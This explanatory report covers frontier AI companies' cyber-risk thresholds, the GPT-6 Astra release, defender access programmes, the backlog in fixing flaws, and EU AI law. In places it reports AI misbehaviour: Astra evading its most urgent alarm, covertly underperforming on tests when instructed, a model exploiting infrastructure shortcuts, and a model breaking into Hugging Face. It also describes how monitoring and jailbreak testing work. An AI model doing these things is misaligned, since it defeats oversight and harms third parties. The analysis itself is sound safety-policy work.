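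Developers start with the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Staff work out how a model could contribute to such harm and set a threshold at the ability that would make that harm significantly more likely. They then run automated tests, each with a warning score chosen in advance, and can ask specialists to examine the model by hand. Separate reports cover what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. Even when a score is high, the company considers other evidence, such as doubts about the test, before reaching a conclusion.

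### Where the companies set their cyber thresholds

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches "Critical" if, without human help, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the people who would fix them) in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

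A model rated High needs safeguards against misuse before release, protection of its weights during development, and safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. For a model rated Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In April 2025 the company had not worked out what those safeguards should be, so its rule was to "halt further development" until it had.

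Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version dates from September 2025, defines "critical capability levels". A model reaches the cyber level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company also sets a lower alert threshold, similar to the early alarm calculated above. According to Google's Gemini 2.5 technical report, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold in 2025 but did not reach the critical level, and the company sped up its work on safeguards.

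The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no cyber threshold. It has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. This gap is surprising because Anthropic developed Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. Anthropic explains that the policy is for the most severe risks, such as existential threats, and that its Usage Policy and other work address the rest. It also keeps separate documents for thresholds set by law, as does OpenAI, whose *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers for cyber offence. Anthropic can still restrict a model because of its hacking skills, but the policy doesn't set a skill level at which it must do so.

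### Who decides, and what lets them proceed anyway?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, advises on whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Google DeepMind also leaves approval to internal governance bodies.

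The companies can change the rules they apply. Anthropic requires its board to approve changes after consulting the trust, and publishes each new version by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, most with fairly small changes.

The February version was a complete rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. Both promises apply only to models that cross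 the threshold for automated research, so hacking ability alone would not require a delay.

OpenAI has a narrower exception, which allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind describes its protections for model weights as recommendations for the whole industry, since one company's precautions achieve little if others don't take them.

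### From test result to release: GPT-6 Astra

The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how such a policy works when models' abilities grow quickly. OpenAI had some warning from earlier models' scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, which rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it deployed the first model that it treated as High. Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra.

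OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company suspected the model's perfect score on ExploitBench partly reflected its memory of old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one it remembered. In the version of the benchmark with recent flaws, it found and exploited two zero-days that the testers hadn't known about.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack widely used software in a laboratory, with up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, the outside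 evaluator, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware but none of the seven hardest, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 overall.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI could have argued that the model was only High, because the first route to Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened ones. Its decision is evidence that companies don't always grade themselves leniently, although an alarming rating also helps to advertise the model.

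OpenAI then had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra doing harm without being asked. The table lists the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | What OpenAI did | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Trained Astra to resist jailbreaks; it refused 91.5% of a set of hostile cyber prompts, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Some prompts still get past this layer |
| Misuse detection | A fast classifier picks out cyber content, and a slower model blocks high-risk answers | An attacker can split the work into steps that look harmless |
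| Account checks | Stricter refusals for risky accounts, possible bans, and vetting for advanced uses | An attacker may take over a vetted account |
| Protection of weights | Encryption, tighter access and limits on data leaving the network | The public summary gives no test results |
| Limits on internal use | Alignment tests before staff could use Astra, a restricted first period, and monitoring whenever it used tools | In tests, Astra sometimes avoided setting off the most urgent alarm |

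OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computation being monitored. A serious alert pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, but an agent can do a lot in that time. The monitoring system for customers can pause a conversation automatically, but it runs while the agent is working, so harm may occur before the pause.

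Four private firms tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards on, and none found a method that met OpenAI's severity criteria. But OpenAI's own testers, who could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks. The company added protections against them and continued testing.

To see whether models would misbehave on their own, OpenAI gave them extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted a tempting shortcut, attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried it in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI cautions that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

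A more worrying result is that a model may be able to hide its ability during tests. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test and hide it, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors on one set of questions, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra covertly underperforming on purpose. Astra did this only when instructed, and its Critical rating rests on attacks it carried out. But a low score from a future model will be harder to trust, and safety policies depend on low scores to show that a model needs no further safeguards.

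The Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, the leadership judged the safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, with vetted defenders to follow. On 22 September OpenAI released two less capable models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It treated them as High and gave them the lighter safeguards it built for the GPT-5.6 models. A threshold policy should work this way, reserving the strongest safeguards for the most dangerous model.

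It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule on Critical models. It paused some training for two weeks after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It also held back its largest training run until 28 August and stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, but let work that met them continue. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet rated Astra Critical, and that the safeguards were ready by the time it did.

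But the framework also called for a Critical *standard*, and OpenAI's public summary describes what the company did for one model, so an outsider couldn't use it to check the next one. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of the rule better than its wording. It would have been in a stronger position if it had written the standard during the 16 months when "halt" was only a placeholder.

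### When anyone can download the model

Most of the safeguards in the table stop working if the developer publishes the weights, because users can then remove the refusals and run the model where the developer can't monitor it. Protecting the weights from theft also becomes pointless. OpenAI's framework treats publication as a major change that may require a new assessment, and its testers are supposed to consider what an attacker could achieve by retraining the model. The main options for a developer that finds a dangerous ability in those tests are to keep the weights private or to try to produce a model that lacks the ability.

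The Chinese company Moonshot tried the second option with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. This is probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why it fails. A developer can't remove those skills without ruining the model for its customers. AISI's tests, described earlier, also suggest that the removal had a limited effect, since the released model roughly matched Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges and refused none of the tasks.

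Removing training data has one advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because a jailbreak can't bring out knowledge that the model never acquired. But someone could put the knowledge back by training the model on available attack material, such as the thousands of recorded attacks from RangeFactory. Moonshot's figures don't measure how much retraining this would take. If retraining took a few hours on a rented computer, removing the data would deter only casual users. If it took months and an expert team, removal would be a useful safeguard, though not enough by itself for a model that scores 81%.

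Moonshot released the model in October and the weights in November, so for a short time it could still have withdrawn the model. A longer gap would give outside testers time to look for dangerous abilities and try retraining the model before the developer releases the weights and can no longer withdraw it.

Open-weight models could also lead to weaker safeguards on closed ones. OpenAI's exception applies when another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, which an open-weight model can hardly have. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. If they do, OpenAI could have grounds to relax its protections, provided it could show that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

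### Should companies write their own thresholds?

The main arguments for company-written thresholds are that developers know more about their models and can act faster. The developer sees a new model first and can examine its reasoning, training and safeguards. OpenAI announced that it was concerned about Astra the morning after reaching that conclusion, based on tests from the previous few days. It was already tightening its internal controls, while government testers still had to arrange their own evaluations. A developer can also replace a test as soon as models start to get perfect scores, as OpenAI did with the tests it had used for its High threshold.

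Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, accepts that developers often see danger first, but warns of "authority without consequence". A developer doesn't know the contracts, local laws or business risks behind each action a customer's agent takes, and the customer usually suffers if the action goes wrong. Wang, who promotes a rival scheme for controlling agents' actions, therefore wants the deploying organisation to have the final say over those actions. That makes sense for the wholesaler's email assistant, but it doesn't help a hospital attacked by a stranger using the model, because the hospital is neither the developer nor the deploying organisation. If authority should go to those who bear the consequences, somebody has to represent the hospital when the developer sets its thresholds.

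A second objection is that the companies assess their own work. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of changes to its policy, including a review of the policy's first year. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, and its explanation that rushed tests are worse is reasonable, but the company still judged its own breach harmless and then loosened the rule it had broken.

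OpenAI and Anthropic both use outside reviewers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations, including METR, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic commissions a review about once a year, but it checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. A fuller outside review of Anthropic's risk reports is required only in certain cases. These reviews make it harder to hide a bad result, but neither company's policy gives an outside reviewer the power to stop a release.

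Competition is a harder problem. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument may well be right, but any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use it, and most probably do. As a check, Anthropic requires its board and trust to explicitly approve any decision that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival in question also helps, but only a little, because OpenAI could keep it with very weak safeguards if the rival has almost none. A minimum standard for every developer would solve the problem better than either measure, and Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which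 safety arguments are adequate.

The last objection is that companies revise thresholds as their models approach them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy. In July it revised the new version's research threshold again, so that a model that greatly sped up research would not cross it if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic replies that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has proved difficult to define. It had also begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models without waiting for them to cross the old threshold, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to avoid work.

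Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold to fix a mistake or to let a model through, because both kinds of change come when a model gets close to the threshold and the threshold's definition starts to matter. The timing of a change would be better evidence if companies had to publish a new threshold several months before applying it and judge models already in testing by the old one. A company would then gain little from changing a threshold to let a particular model through. Anthropic's current rule allows it to publish a change on the day it takes effect.

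## Can defenders be given a head start over attackers?

A developer whose model reaches a dangerous level of cyber ability has options between releasing it to everyone and withholding it. One is staged access, in which the developer gives the model first to vetted users, usually defenders, and later to other people, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. The defenders use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have a model that can find the same ones. This makes better use of a delay than withholding the model from everyone, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whatever models attackers get later.

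The delay is short because the best open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones. In that time, defenders have to find a flaw, confirm it is real, write a patch to fix it and get people to install it. Suppose attackers will have a comparable model in five months. If a flaw takes a day to find, three weeks to check, two weeks to patch and two months to reach most users, defenders finish almost two months early. But if the report first spends three months in a queue, attackers can find the flaw about five weeks before most users have the patch.

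### Who got access, and on what terms

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept the model from the public because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. The model had already found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that people had missed for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens, ten times the price of GPT-5.4. It also gave $4 million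 to open-source security organisations.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. In October Anthropic opened a larger verification programme with three access tiers and moved the Glasswing members into the "Specialized Access" tier. Security teams now apply for the tier that suits their work.

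OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and admitted individuals as well as organisations from the start. By April OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Participants could use a version of GPT-5.4 that is less likely to refuse legitimate security work. OpenAI's stated principle is that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026).

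OpenAI's current offer, Daybreak, has two levels. Blue covers common defensive work with the company's ordinary models, and Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reported that NATO had used as many as 300 billion tokens a month. That figure measures NATO's use of the models, not the number of flaws it has repaired.

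A broad programme reaches more defenders, but it also creates more accounts for attackers to steal. Identity checks can't confirm what users intend to do.

### How long is the defender's window?

OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI before strong attacking abilities become widely available. Co-founder Greg Brockman made the case in *The Defender's Window* in the summer, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He argues that AI makes old flaws easier for both sides to find, but that defenders control the systems and can change them. He asked the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol to check a personal website, and it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. This was an easy case because the owner could approve every change and no essential service, such as medical treatment or water supply,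 depended on the site.

In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to require developers, hosts, deploying organisations and users to secure the systems they control. It also asked governments to help modernise cyber defences and to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before release.

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August supported by more than 150 organisations, asks governments to fund defence at essential services that lack staff or budget, and to speed up trusted access for the suppliers of critical infrastructure. Hospitals, water utilities and local governments would get AI tools, authorised testing and hands-on help.

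OpenAI sells such tools, so it would profit if governments agreed. But we don't have to rely on OpenAI for the claim that the window is short, because AISI measured the lag independently. The claim that defenders currently have the advantage is weaker. In April, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said that attackers "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm" (Help Net Security, *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, 2026). The window is therefore open only for flaws that take one of the best models to find. Attackers have long been able to exploit weak passwords and old, unpatched software without such models.

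### Does repair keep pace with discovery?

Repair has gone best where the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. Anthropic's May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Companies that used Anthropic's public scanning product on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In open-source projects, by contrast, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, though Anthropic expected many more patches soon.

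By November, maintainers had still fixed few of the flaws reported to them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites the security firm VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, a fix rate of about 4%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this "a staggering failure".

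The ledger contains only part of Anthropic's data. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's figures with those on Anthropic's separate dashboard. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives some of the same numbers.

| Figure for 2 November 2026 | What it counts | What it doesn't measure |
|---|---|---|
| 37,966 | Possible flaws that Anthropic's models found | How many are real, since people have checked only about 17% |
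| 6,009 of 6,376 | Checked findings that outside reviewers confirmed | New, useful discoveries, since duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix count as valid |
| 5,087 | Findings reported to maintainers of 680 projects | How many of them matter |
| 629 | Flaws for which maintainers have published a fix | Whether users have installed it |
| 217 | Ledger entries with the status "fixed" | Fixes that the ledger has missed |

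None of these figures includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Glasswing may have done the most good through those fixes.

The 629 published fixes are a better measure than the 217 ledger entries, and they raise the share repaired to about 12%. More than half of the reports in the November total had also reached maintainers within the previous two months, since an earlier VulnCheck post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), counted only 2,096 in early September. Anthropic normally allows 90 days before it publishes details. VulnCheck also suspects that a bug in the ledger inflates the number reported, which would make the share repaired look too low. But even if all 629 fixes were for the September reports, they would cover only 30% of them. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and chose the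 least flattering figure, but it is right that repair has fallen far behind.

### What the wider totals measure

The number of publicly recorded flaws has also risen sharply. VulnCheck counted 93,450 for 2026 by 9 November. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the total passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The total counts flaws that people have found and published, so it can rise while software gets safer. It leaves out flaws that companies fix without publishing and ones that attackers keep secret.

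Clubic also reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Because the total number of flaws has more than doubled, the number exploited has too, from under 700 to about 1,400. These figures include only detected attacks, and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. The figures also don't measure damage, since one exploited flaw may affect a single company or thousands.

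Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But a programme that succeeded in getting flaws repaired before attackers used them would also produce a low number. At the average rate, attackers would have exploited about six, and the difference between two and six is too small to show which explanation is right.

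Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the volume. A rich company with its own engineers can evidently repair flaws on this scale. Microsoft bundles many fixes into each update, but its customers still have to test and install the updates. The October figure doesn't show how many customers have done so.

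### Where repairs get stuck

The first bottleneck is checking the possible flaws that AI models find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000. Between 26 August and 2 November, outside reviewers checked 1,368 more, or about 20 a day, while Anthropic's models added nearly 12,000. At that rate, the reviewers would need more than four years to clear the 31,590 still waiting in November.

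Some projects have agreed to receive reports that nobody has checked, which shortens Anthropic's queue but moves the work to the maintainers. Cornelißen puts the number at nearly 5,000. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they had received from Anthropic's scanner. They confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Exaggerated severity ratings add to the problem, because maintainers can't tell which reports to read first. In one analysis Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

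Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to help get flaws fixed. Cornelißen runs a small scanning service that confirms every finding and includes evidence a maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These figures are Cornelißen's own, and a few willing projects are much easier to work with than 680. Still, a maintainer with an hour to spare can do more with one reliable report than with ten doubtful ones. OpenAI has a similar project with the security firm Trail of Bits, in which experts check the findings and help write and test patches.

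Even a perfect report helps only if someone acts on it, and many open-source projects depend on a few people with little time or money. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and in May some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, which saves its maintainers some work but also lets attackers read the reports.

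Old equipment is even harder to patch. A water plant may rely on a controller whose manufacturer no longer issues patches, or one that the operator can't restart without interrupting the supply. The August open letter recommends compensating controls for systems that can't safely take a patch. For example, the plant could disconnect the controller from the internet and allow only a few named machines to send it commands. The flaw remains, so someone has to keep checking that these restrictions work. Using a model to find ten more flaws in the same controller would help little, because the remedy is the same.

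Patching quickly can itself cause outages. In mid-November, separate outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA within a week. The government and the companies found no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026). But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. An organisation can reduce this risk by installing a patch on a few machines first and keeping a way to reverse it, although both take time.

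Anthropic plans to shorten the deadlines from January 2027, giving maintainers 30 days to deal with serious flaws before the details become public, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). This could expose users of any project that can't finish in time. VulnCheck criticizes Anthropic for the number of duplicates in the ledger, but that number is also a good argument for the shorter deadline. It rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which suggests that other people are finding the same flaws. Attackers may be finding them too, and secrecy doesn't protect users from attackers who already know about a flaw. A fixed 30 days still seems too rigid for volunteers. Anthropic could give a project more time when the maintainers are working on a fix, or help them write it.

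### What has the federal clearinghouse done?

Many organisations may find the same flaw independently, so it would help to combine their reports. Insurance Journal reported that an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a clearinghouse through which AI companies and federal agencies would exchange information about vulnerabilities. The White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. Its members include CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department, along with open-source organisations and infrastructure providers that the government didn't name.

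Gold Eagle is supposed to collect vulnerability findings, pick out the most urgent and coordinate repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the initiative doesn't order companies to fix anything. At the launch, the administration hadn't said which agency would run it, how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes or how it would protect sensitive data. The last omission is serious because a central list of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to attackers.

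In August, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts considered the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown, but thought the initiative could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful if attackers exploit only about one flaw in 70, but it wouldn't give volunteers more time to fix flaws. The government doesn't seem to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has received or helped to repair, so there is no good evidence yet that it has made a difference. A monthly count of reports received, duplicates removed and fixes installed would be a simple way to find out.

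### Admission is not readiness

A place in an access programme gives an organisation a tool, but not the staff or procedures to use it. Kale (2026) makes this point in *The waitlist is not the control* about businesses that treat a vendor's approval as proof that they are ready. Suppose a water utility with two IT employees gets access and the model finds 300 real flaws. If the employees can safely fix five a week, they will need 60 weeks, far longer than the head start is likely to last. They also need to decide which systems the model may access, since an agent searching for weaknesses in a live system could accidentally interrupt the water supply. A programme could ask applicants who will check the findings, who can approve a repair and how they would undo a bad one.

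Small organisations were also largely missing from the first group of Glasswing partners. They still benefit when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs software they use, and starting with shared software was probably the quickest way to protect the most people. But those repairs don't fix a hospital's weak passwords or badly configured servers. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, the 2,000 organisations and workspaces in OpenAI's programme amount to 1% of that total.

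OpenAI has responded by offering $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help, which it hopes defenders will use within six months. It is giving priority to groups including water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. The training and technical help matter as much as the access. OpenAI is running a pilot with an organisation that already supports thousands of public bodies, in which trainers will help water utilities and others check findings and coordinate repairs. It hasn't published results, and the $1 billion figure doesn't measure how many systems become safer.

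Many small organisations will probably get these models through a company that manages their security. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* warns that this shifts more of the oversight risk to such companies. They may be able to log in to hundreds of customers' systems, and attackers already abuse the remote management tools they use. In one security firm's data, that abuse made up 26% of detections on customers' devices. These companies should therefore have to meet stricter security requirements than any single customer.

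Some critics would drop most restrictions on access. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that these restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, because attackers can switch to open-weight models while defenders who fail to get into an access programme must use weaker tools. Saxe wants companies to make strong cyber abilities widely available in closed models and to rely on monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

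Saxe is right that restrictions become harder to justify as open-weight models catch up. But attackers also use closed models, as the February attack with commercial services showed, and monitoring can fail. Wider access also wouldn't automatically produce more repairs. If thousands more people scan the same open-source projects, the maintainers will mostly get more duplicate reports, whereas a hospital or software company that scans its own systems can act on the results at once. AI developers should therefore prioritize applicants who can change the systems they test, and pay people to check and repair software that has no owner who can do this.

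## What do binding laws require?

Standards, company policies and access programmes work only if organisations choose to follow them. Laws add duties that a regulator can enforce, and several now apply to generative AI. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the most detailed. It covers any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever it is based, and regulates AI systems according to their use and the largest models according to their capability.

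### High-risk uses in the EU

Article 15 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, credit checks, law enforcement and running critical infrastructure. The company that puts such a system on the market must ensure it has an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The article lists attacks to guard against where relevant, including poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Prompt injection, such as a malicious instruction in an email, fits the last category, although the article doesn't name it. The article doesn't set a minimum level of security because European standards bodies are writing the details. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

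These duties depend on a system's purpose, not on how much damage an attacker could do with it. The clinic's booking assistant isn't high-risk if it only arranges appointments, but it would be if it decided which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The wholesaler's email assistant isn't high-risk, even though it meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. Both businesses must still protect personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, which matters more than the AI Act for many ordinary users of generative AI. The regulation has applied since 2018 and allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover for poor security.

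Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed it six days before that date. Systems for listed uses such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake this for a general pause. The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose model duties, and it added bans. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content became illegal on 2 December 2026.

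The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers far more products, including almost all hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must provide secure default settings and security updates, normally for at least five years. Their duty to report exploited flaws began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of turnover. The law covers a phone app with a built-in model, along with any remote processing the app needs, but generally not a chatbot that people only use through a website. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act.

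The ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities is difficult to apply to language models, because prompt injection is a known weakness that nobody can fully repair. Manufacturers will probably have to argue that limits on permissions prevent attackers from exploiting it in their product.

### The most capable models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with the strictest duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the definition, which covers significant effects on the EU market that can spread at scale because of a model's reach or its harm to safety, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers can estimate the number for an ordinary language model as

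$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The model with 520 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens mentioned earlier would need about $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, more than three times the threshold.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

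Under Article 55, developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, 2025).

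Developers of open-weight models have the same duties, but most people who alter those models do not. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as its developer only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original model, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

Most of the detail on what the EU AI Act requires of generative AI developers is in a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign. Developers that don't sign are still bound by the Act and must show the Commission that they comply in some other way.

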